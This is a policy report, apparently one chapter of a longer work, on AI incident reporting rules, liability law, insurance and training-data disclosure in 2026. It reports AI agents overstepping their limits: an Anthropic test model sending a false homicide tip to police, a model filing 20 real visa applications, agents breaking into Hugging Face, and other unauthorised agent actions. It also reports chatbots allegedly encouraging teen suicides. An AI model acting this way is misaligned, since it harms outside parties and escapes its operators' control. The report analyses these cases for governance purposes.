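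A reporting deadline also has no effect until the company notices the problem. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The tip went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar. New York's 72-hour limit, had it applied, could have shortened only the few days between detection and notification. The 84-day figure for Medicare runs from the breach itself, so it includes both the time OpenAI took to discover the breach and the time it took to tell Australia.

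In the TechRadar article, an executive at a security company writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He counts more than 80 himself, but his company has a commercial interest in the problem, and his figure includes cases the laboratories did not report themselves.

In October, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA responded with voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits its operator set. The definition does not require harm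 to outsiders. A case in Hoefer's article fits it. An Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications.

The guidance excludes actions that an attacker induced, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. The same unauthorised payment could therefore be a control incident or an ordinary cybersecurity matter, depending on whether an attacker induced it. The TechRadar article calls this a blind spot and criticises the guidance for being written for laboratories and not for their victims. But the guidance does recommend that laboratories notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*), though the guidance is weak because laboratories can ignore it.

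### Harms that appear only in the totals

The Hugging Face break-in happened at a specific time and place, and the victim noticed it. A biased hiring tool may produce nothing that looks like an incident, because each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, and most applicants for most jobs are rejected.

Suppose a hiring tool recommends 30% of white applicants and 20% of equally qualified Black applicants. If an employer has 50 applicants from each group, the tool will recommend 15 white applicants and 10 Black applicants on average. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four even if the tool treated everyone alike, so the employer has little reason for alarm. If 20 such employers pooled their records, they would have 1,000 applicants from each group, with an average of 300 white and 200 Black applicants recommended. A gap that large would arise by chance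 less than once in a million times. Even then, nobody could tell which 100 of the 800 rejected Black applicants a fair tool would have recommended.

Only the vendor is likely to hold all those records, and it needs data on race to do the calculation. Deadlines like the EU's run from when the company becomes aware of an incident, which gives a vendor a reason not to look for one. The 2026 amendments make looking easier by widening the legal basis for processing sensitive data to detect bias, but Orrick points out that they do not require anyone to do it. Providers of high-risk systems will have a general duty to monitor their products after sale, but whether they find discrimination will depend on what they choose to measure.

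The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report serious incidents and also any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious ones if it could change the balance of a device's benefits and risks. A similar rule for hiring software could require vendors to compare selection rates between groups every few months and report gaps above a set size. The rule would reduce privacy somewhat, but vendors would have to report a pattern even if no single rejection counted as an incident.

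The OECD's definition of an AI incident already includes "a series of events", which fits this kind of harm. But the OECD's incident monitor relies on press reports, so it would list the hiring tool only after a journalist or a lawsuit exposed it.

### Near misses and confidentiality

Near misses can also go unreported because there may be no victim to complain. Often only the company knows that an agent almost escaped a test or that someone almost obtained help with a weapon. If reporting a near miss brings a lawsuit or a fine, while staying quiet carries no penalty, many companies will stay quiet. Employees who report dangers internally can make it riskier for a company to stay quiet, but a regulator cannot rely on employees to do this.

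According to Hoefer, a useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, and what its engineers knew. Those details help other developers avoid the same failure, but they also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove that the company was at fault. Lawmakers can encourage candour by keeping reports secret or banning their use in court, but a person harmed by the system may need those details to get compensation.

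Commercial aviation deals with this by separating near misses from accidents. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood their landing instructions and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a confidential reporting system soon afterwards. It had NASA run the system because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

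NASA removes names from the reports and publishes what remains. The FAA does not use the reports to punish pilots unless they involve a crime or an accident, and it waives penalties for most inadvertent violations that pilots report within ten days. Accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates and publishes its findings. Federal law bars the board's conclusions as evidence in damages suits, but families can read them and use much of the factual record. This system gives the public detailed accounts of accidents while protecting people who report near misses.

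AI companies could have a similar arrangement, though removing names would work less well. There are thousands of flights a day but only a handful of large frontier developers, so a detailed account of an escaped agent might identify its maker. Aviation's arrangement also mainly protects individual pilots, whereas AI laws would shield the companies that profit from the product. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and a separate agency as one of the main design decisions.

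California's law protects confidentiality but gives no immunity. The public sees only an anonymised annual summary, which is of little use to someone who wants to know whether a particular system harmed them. The law also leaves out most near misses, the events that most need confidentiality.

### American proposals in late 2026

The White House began pressing for faster reports in October. Its new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. Congress has several more detailed proposals but has not passed any of them.

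The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. If someone's life were in immediate danger, developers would also have to tell the police within 24 hours. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. Loss of control would have to be reported even without the death or injury that California requires, so the Hugging Face break-in would very probably qualify.

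Members of the public could also file reports, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. Only anonymised totals would be published, once a year. Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill in November to widen its incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill in the U.S. House, does more about near misses. Developers would have seven days to report attempts to evade human oversight, thefts of model parameters and dangerous new capabilities. They would also have to report events that would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety if luck alone had not prevented them. This leaves out events that the company's own safeguards stopped, though those can also reveal a weakness. The October guidance from NIST and its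 partners defines a near miss more broadly, as anything that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

Moran's bill offers far more protection than aviation does. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no government could use its contents to regulate the company or take enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a danger. Reports would also be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. These protections would apply even when people had been hurt, and victims could sue only with evidence they obtained independently. If such a law had covered the Medicare breach, the US government might have learned of it within days of OpenAI learning of it, but Australia could still have had to wait for OpenAI to tell it. A version that gave immunity only for near misses would keep most of the incentive to report them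 and restrict victims less.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell that would cover loss of control over agents, dangerous cyber capabilities, failed safeguards and unsafe self-improvement. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to make reporting breaches mandatory. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would have developers report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Baker Botts says the bill would override some state laws on the subject.

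None of these would clearly oblige a vendor to report a biased hiring tool. A bill from Representative Deborah Ross might cover one, since it concerns flaws in AI systems generally, but reporting under it would be voluntary. NIST is also considering guidance on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. That guidance could cover bias, but it wouldn't require anyone to report it.

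Settling on a definition of "critical" may take years, even if it covers only catastrophic risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which four years later still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident.

One reporting system could cover both present harms and catastrophic risk. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, urged the UK government to collect reports of misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons, together with reports of harm from AI companions. According to UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents*, the proposal also covered bias and discrimination in the underlying models. The think tank suggested that the government start with its own uses of AI, where officials can require reports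 without waiting for a new law on companies.

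## Legal liability

Legal liability needs few new officials, because the courts already exist and claimants' lawyers do most of the investigating. It works better against present harms than against catastrophes, which can cause more damage than a company can pay for.

### What a claimant must prove

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Keith (2026), in *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*, reports on a congressional panel that went through the four elements of negligence, listed in the table below.

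Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. A company that blasts rock near houses pays for the damage even if it took every precaution, because courts treat blasting as abnormally dangerous. It is unclear whether they would treat the training of advanced AI the same way.

Product liability, the law on defective products, draws on both negligence and strict liability. A claim about a bad design or a missing warning may rest on either, depending on the state. Discrimination claims come from separate statutes.

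| Type of claim | What the claimant must prove | A likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury | The company was as careful as a reasonable firm would be |
| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | The activity is abnormally dangerous, and that danger caused the injury | The activity is not unusually dangerous |
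| Product liability | The system is a product, its design or warnings were defective, and the defect caused the injury | The system is a service, or the user misused it |
| Discrimination by "disparate impact" | A practice rejects a protected group disproportionately, whatever anyone intended | The practice measures something the job requires |

### Injuries from chatbots

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She said Character.AI's chatbot had encouraged him. In 2025 the court let her product liability claims go forward (Dickinson Wright, *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent*, 2026). The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026. The court then dismissed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and gave them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI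 agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Nolan reported that the companies had also agreed "in principle" to settle several similar suits (*Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026).

The parties settled before a jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the vast majority of tort cases (private claims for injury) end in dismissal or settlement, so courts seldom establish the facts or set a precedent. A settlement can compensate a family, but other developers learn little from it about what reasonable care requires.

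*Raine v. OpenAI* is ongoing. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued in August 2025. They allege that the company sold a defective product that gave their son instructions for suicide, and that the company failed to warn parents of known dangers, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It cites Adam's history of suicidal thoughts and says he misused the chatbot, since its terms of service forbid users to ask about self-harm. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI programmed it to act.

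A California court has grouped *Raine* with similar suits, listed in its *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The group had grown to 33 cases by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The cases mostly allege strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

A central question in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. Judges have approached this question differently for social media. According to National Law Review, a California state judge found in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge examined each disputed feature separately. If ChatGPT is a service, the families can still sue for negligence, but they must show that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would.

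*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. The states mainly allege that the company advertised harmful products as safe. Their complaints discuss suicide, bad medical advice and the collection of children's data, and also cite the Hugging Face break-in. Iowa added a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. One lawsuit can therefore cover both present harms and the loss of control that AI safety researchers worry about.

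Florida sued OpenAI in June. Besides money, the state wants a court to stop the company from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails", Dickinson Wright reports. Such an order would apply before a disaster, so its value would not depend on whether OpenAI could pay for the damage. But a judge would have to decide which guardrails were good enough, probably with less technical help than a regulator has.

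### Discrimination in hiring

Liability can also cover harms that are visible only across many cases, which incident reports tend to miss. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's screening software, and every application failed. He sued Workday in 2023, relying mainly on disparate impact.

Software vendors often say that the employer makes the decision. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' "agent", according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that on June 22, 2026 she refused to dismiss most of the amended complaint. Her order let applicants from other states use California's discrimination law. The plaintiffs had alleged that the scoring and rejections came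 from Workday's operations in California, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

None of this means the software is biased. The June order was not a ruling on the merits, and Workday says in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that its customers control their own hiring. But as *Mobley v. Workday* continues, the plaintiffs can demand records that no single applicant could obtain, and those records may show whether the software rejects some groups more often. The case has moved slowly, however, and more than three years after Mobley sued, the court was still deciding which claims to hear.

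### Crimes by users and by agents

Causation is harder to prove when a user commits a crime with a chatbot's help. OpenAI faces three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI denies that it has a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

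A developer could make the first argument after a biological attack, so these cases matter for catastrophic risk too. A duty to warn might help the police stop someone planning such an attack. It would also encourage companies to read more private conversations and report more people, which would lead to more mistakes like the false homicide tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

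The agent break-ins may involve no human criminal. Dickinson Wright explains that the main federal hacking law generally requires intentional conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agents were doing. Negligence fits these cases better. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti compares the developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. Courts have traditionally gone further with wild animals and held their owners strictly liable, so the tiger's owner would be liable even if the cage had been locked.

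Contracts can shift the cost of liability from AI providers to their customers. Dickinson Wright describes a large AI provider whose new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the system's mistakes. Outsiders such as Hugging Face can still sue the provider because they never agreed to those terms. But a customer that accepts them may have to pay for a flaw that only the developer can fix.

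### New laws in Europe and the United States

The European Union has made it easier to claim compensation for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court presumes that the defect or link exists unless the company rebuts the presumption.

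The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover discrimination or privacy loss on their own, so it would not help someone in Mobley's position. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a company like Hugging Face could not. The directive also stops member states from capping a producer's total liability. But it keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer might use that defence after a loss of control that no test had predicted.

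A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault, including some about discrimination. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. People who bring such claims depend largely on each country's rules of evidence.

In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). That would settle the main dispute in the ChatGPT cases. The bill tracker PolicyRisk lists four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product unreasonably dangerous when sold. Claimants would have to show that their claim was more likely true than not. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD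 Act* also has a part on "unconscionable" limits on liability, which might void terms like those Dickinson Wright describes. States could keep stronger protections, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*.

Critics in *Reason* say the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the wider economy. The bill has not become law, and WTFVote's page *AI LEAD Act* lists no action since the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. Like every other bill before Congress, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless it passes by then.

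Two newer proposals are about agents that hack:

- The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced on October 1, 2026, would extend the federal hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards.
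- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports. Crowell & Moring describe it as a right to sue over hacking incidents. It appears to be the House bill that Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, called draft legislation on October 7.

Other proposals would protect developers. PYMNTS reports that the RISE Act would leave doctors, lawyers and other professionals responsible for checking an AI tool's advice, provided the developer published the model's specifications. California's SB 813 proposed legal protection in return for certification. The Los Angeles Times reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers the AI laboratories were asking for a "liability exemption" and that he opposed it.

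### The judgment-proof problem

Easier rules of proof do not help victims if the disaster bankrupts the company. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a party that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to be careful or to buy insurance.

Suppose a firm worth $50 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the firm can lose no more than the $50 billion it owns, so its expected payment is at most $50 million a year, or 5% of the expected harm. Its victims or the public bear the rest.

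Now suppose the same firm's chatbot causes 100 injuries a year, each costing $10 million. The expected harm is again $1 billion a year, but this time the firm can pay for all of it. If it considered only its legal bills, it would value preventing those injuries twenty times as highly as preventing the disaster. A firm with one safety team would have a financial reason to move engineers away from work on catastrophic risk, even though liability had not made a catastrophe more profitable.

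A larger firm has a stronger incentive to prevent harm, but even one worth $500 billion would expect to pay no more than half of the expected harm. Its value might also collapse after a disaster, leaving less for the victims.

Strict liability is usually better for claimants, but here it can give a firm less reason to take precautions than negligence does. Suppose extra safety work costing $40 million a year would halve the chance of the disaster. Expected harm would fall by $500 million a year, so the work is worth doing. Under strict liability, the work would cut the $50 billion firm's expected payment from $50 million a year to $25 million. That saving is less than the work costs, so the firm would refuse. Under negligence, a firm that did the work would owe nothing even if the disaster happened, so it would save the whole $50 million and do the work. This advantage disappears if the work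 costs more than $50 million a year. It also depends on judges knowing which precautions are reasonable, which is difficult for systems that even their developers do not fully understand.

### Punitive damages after a warning

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that when a small accident reveals an uninsurable risk, courts should charge the defendant for that risk, because nobody could collect enough after a catastrophe. A jury would estimate how much danger the accident had revealed and add punitive damages to the victim's compensation.

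In the example, the firm fails to cover $950 million of expected harm a year. Suppose it has a 10% chance each year of a small accident that exposes the danger. Courts could make up the shortfall by adding $950 million ÷ 0.1, or $9.5 billion, to the award for each such accident. The firm can afford that, and it would face the full expected cost of its conduct.

The scheme fails if warnings are too rare. If one came every hundred years, the award would have to be $95 billion, which is more than a $50 billion firm could pay. Such a firm could pay only if warnings came at least once every 53 years or so. The warnings must also hurt someone, since nobody can sue over a near miss that had no victim. The Hugging Face break-in did have a victim, but a jury would have struggled to say how much it raised the estimated chance of mass deaths. If the jury put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in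 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the right award would fall from $9.5 billion to $950 million.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that suitable warning accidents may be hard to find, and that the size of an award may be too noisy a signal to make developers more careful. It adds that the proposal would change tort law a great deal and might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the small accident did $10 million of damage, a $9.5 billion award would be 950 times the compensation. A legislature could authorise such awards, but they would still be subject to the constitutional limit.

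### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead require developers to buy liability insurance. The developer would then pay for some of the risk every year, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the developer's safety work and lower the premium if that work improved.

Insurers can't provide enough cover for the worst cases. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses about $20 billion as a loss that insurers could feasibly cover in full or in large part. Adding that to the example firm's $50 billion would give victims $70 billion, or 7% of their $1 trillion in losses. Compulsory insurance therefore works best for serious accidents that cause well under $1 trillion in damage, including many that would meet California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

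Mandatory insurance would affect a small developer much more than a large one. If a firm worth $100 million ran the same 1-in-1,000 risk, its expected payment without insurance would be only $100,000 a year. A fair premium for $20 billion of cover would be $20 million a year, a fifth of the firm's value, before the insurer's costs and profit. Critics usually object that such a rule would drive small companies out, but size is a poor reason to exempt a firm that really is that dangerous. The law should not require that much cover from a firm that only builds a customer-service tool on someone else's model.

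Open-ended liability can also make insurers withdraw. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that in the 1980s, uncertainty about tort awards left vaccine makers, day-care providers and municipalities unable to afford insurance, or sometimes unable to get it at all. AI insurers would have less experience to draw on than insurers had then, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums.

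### Liability caps with public backing

The panel that Keith covered also discussed nuclear power as another model. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American reactor operator buys private insurance, and all operators contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. Total liability is capped at roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any losses above that.

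*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar arrangement for "Critical AI Occurrences". Victims would not have to prove fault, and only the developer would be liable, which would reduce litigation over whether the developer, the cloud provider or the customer should pay. The cap on liability would keep the risk insurable.

A liability cap can weaken a firm's incentive to prevent harm. A $20 billion cap would reduce the example firm's expected payment from $50 million to $20 million a year. The paper replies that a company's solvency already limits what it pays. This answers the objection for a firm worth $20 billion or less, but the cap would protect another $30 billion of the example firm's assets.

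The remedy is to charge for the public backing, and *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* favours a government programme with risk-based premiums. In the example, the government would cover the $980 billion above the cap and charge the firm $980 million a year. The firm's total expected cost would then be $1 billion a year, equal to the expected harm. Halving the risk would save it $500 million, far more than the $40 million cost of the safety work. If the backing were free, halving the risk would save the firm only $10 million, so it would not do the work.

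Premiums have an advantage over punitive damages because the government can collect them before anything goes wrong. But officials would have to estimate the same unknown probability that juries would under Weil's proposal, and companies would lobby for a low estimate. The government could also run out of money after a large enough disaster, and compensation is useless after human extinction. A premium could still discourage a developer from taking that risk, but a rule that stopped the activity would be more reliable.

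### A common base and a separate layer

A single liability regime can govern proof in cases of both present harm and catastrophe. Clear rules on whether AI is a product, access to the developer's records, and limits on contracts that shift liability to customers would help an injured teenager's family as well as the victims of a large cyberattack. Discrimination needs its own statutes, but claims under them can rely on the same access to evidence. Overall, though, ordinary liability does more to address present harms than catastrophic risk.

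Extreme losses need a separate layer that applies only to models capable of causing them and is funded by charges that developers pay in advance. That layer will be harder to enact than the common base because the premium depends on the probability of a disaster, which is disputed. The example firm would owe the government $980 million a year if that probability were 1 in 1,000, and $9.8 million if it were 1 in 100,000.

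## Disclosure of training data and of dangerous capabilities

People usually have to sue to get a company's internal records, but disclosure laws make companies publish some of that information before anyone is hurt. Politicians call all such laws "transparency", but people who ask for transparency want different kinds of information. Some want to know what went into a model, including copyrighted works, personal data and the labour of people who write and label examples. Others want to know what the finished model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how the developer uses it internally.

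| Information | Who wants it | What they would do with it | What the developer fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted works used in training | Authors, artists, publishers | Demand payment, sue, or block the company's web crawler | Lawsuits, licence fees, and rivals copying its choice of data |
| Personal data used in training | Users, privacy regulators | Object, request deletion, or investigate | Fines and orders to delete data |
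| Make-up of the data | Bias researchers, business customers | Look for missing groups and unreliable sources | Discrimination claims and lost sales |
| Labour | Data workers, unions | Compare pay and conditions | Higher costs and bad publicity |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Safety researchers, security agencies | Judge whether release is safe, and prepare defences | Helping attackers, and pressure to delay the release |
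| Safeguards | Safety researchers, business customers | Look for gaps | Showing attackers how to get around them |
| Internal use | Safety researchers, regulators | Spot a loss of control before release | Exposing unreleased products and research methods |

Elon Musk's company xAI is suing California over its training data disclosure law, and its lawsuit describes datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, from the European think tank Open Future, suggests another motive for secrecy, which is that developers may not want to admit that they all rely on much the same public data. If so, the trade-secret argument is stronger for data that a company licensed or commissioned than for web pages that everyone collects.

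### Training-data summaries in the European Union

Since August 2, 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The duty also covers open-source models, and developers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The summaries are meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights.

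*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the Commission's six-page template. One part covers the model and the size of its training data, and another covers the sources, including public and private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. The last part covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. Journalists' unions had wanted more detail, and the European Federation of Journalists criticises the template on their behalf in *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025).

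Few companies complied before the Commission could fine them. A search by Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by January 12, 2026. In March, leading developers such as OpenAI and Google still had published none, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Enforcement began on August 2, and five days later the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin counted 39 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, the count in the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had reached 80, and the lab believed another 46 models needed a summary but had none. New releases explain some of the growth, but the timing suggests that the threat of fines mattered.

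The threat has done less to improve the summaries' quality. The group grades each summary on 242 points covering how clear, complete and consistent it is and how easily people can find and use it. Pleias, a small French developer, received the top grade of A+ for both transparency and usefulness. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received nothing above C+ for either. In August the group found that no company had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template calls for them. The grades mostly measure the documents, since the graders cannot inspect the datasets to check whether the answers are true.

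### California's AB 2013 and the xAI lawsuit

California's AB 2013 has required similar summaries since January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones, and has no size threshold. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) goes through the 12 topics a summary must cover, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. Neither AB 2013 nor the EU template requires developers to disclose the pay or working conditions of data workers.

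AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. California would probably enforce it through the state's general law against unfair competition.

xAI sued on December 29, 2025. It argues that the law compels it to speak, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the law calls only for high-level facts about a product, which help people compare systems and work out where biases might come from. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, as Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI at the hearing on November 18, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure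 Law*, though one of them asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remains in force.

An earlier ruling from the same court may matter more for disclosures about dangerous capabilities. On November 9 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but blocked requirements to report supply-chain emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026). A summary of datasets resembles the permitted emissions reports because it is a factual account of a company's own inputs, while a published assessment of catastrophic risk is closer to the blocked climate-risk reports. The ruling was preliminary and did not concern AI, but a developer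 could try the same argument against SB 53.

### Safety frameworks and transparency reports

SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, deals with capabilities and requires nothing about training data. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a capability could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does in response. The framework also covers outside assessment, the protection of model parameters from theft, and risks from the company's own use of its models. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

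A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large ones must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card, the long technical report that many developers already publish with a model, can satisfy this duty. Companies may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must generally describe what they left out and why.

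These reports are due only at release, so they would have given no warning of the Hugging Face break-in, which involved agents that were being tested. Large developers also send California's emergency office a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the public does not see it. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar publication requirements from January 1, 2027.

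The EU divides public and confidential information differently. Blankvoort and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of their training data but lets them meet most of its other documentation duties in confidence. Much of the mandatory reporting on a model's dangers therefore goes only to officials.

### What OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and published documents of both kinds. The seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives sizes in the template's broad bands: more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The only public dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and it does not say which of the archive's dated releases it used. OpenAI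 lists types of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals", where the template calls for the most relevant domain names.

Some answers are hard to interpret. OpenAI ticked "no" for training on users' interactions with the model but "yes" for interactions with its other services, which include ChatGPT. It dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded. It may have used pages that someone else collected, but it does not say so. In its California disclosure, which covers all its systems together, OpenAI puts the start of data collection at around 2018, according to Popular AI. Readers cannot tell whether the two dates describe different things.

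A website owner who knows the name of OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, can look for it in server logs and block it, but blocking it does not affect models already trained on the site's pages.

OpenAI is much more specific about danger. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* warns that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company also says it protects its internal work by isolating the models more strictly, encrypting saved copies, monitoring everything the models do, and requiring an alignment test before staff can use them.

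OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a public record of changes. Six days after release, OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training and how one test related to the Hugging Face incident. It added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. These details affect how much outsiders should trust the results, and outsiders depended on OpenAI to supply them.

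### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, combines disclosure of training data and of dangerous capabilities in one score. A company earns one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. For the December 2025 edition, seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, wrote reports on their own flagship models. The researchers compiled reports on six other companies, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*.

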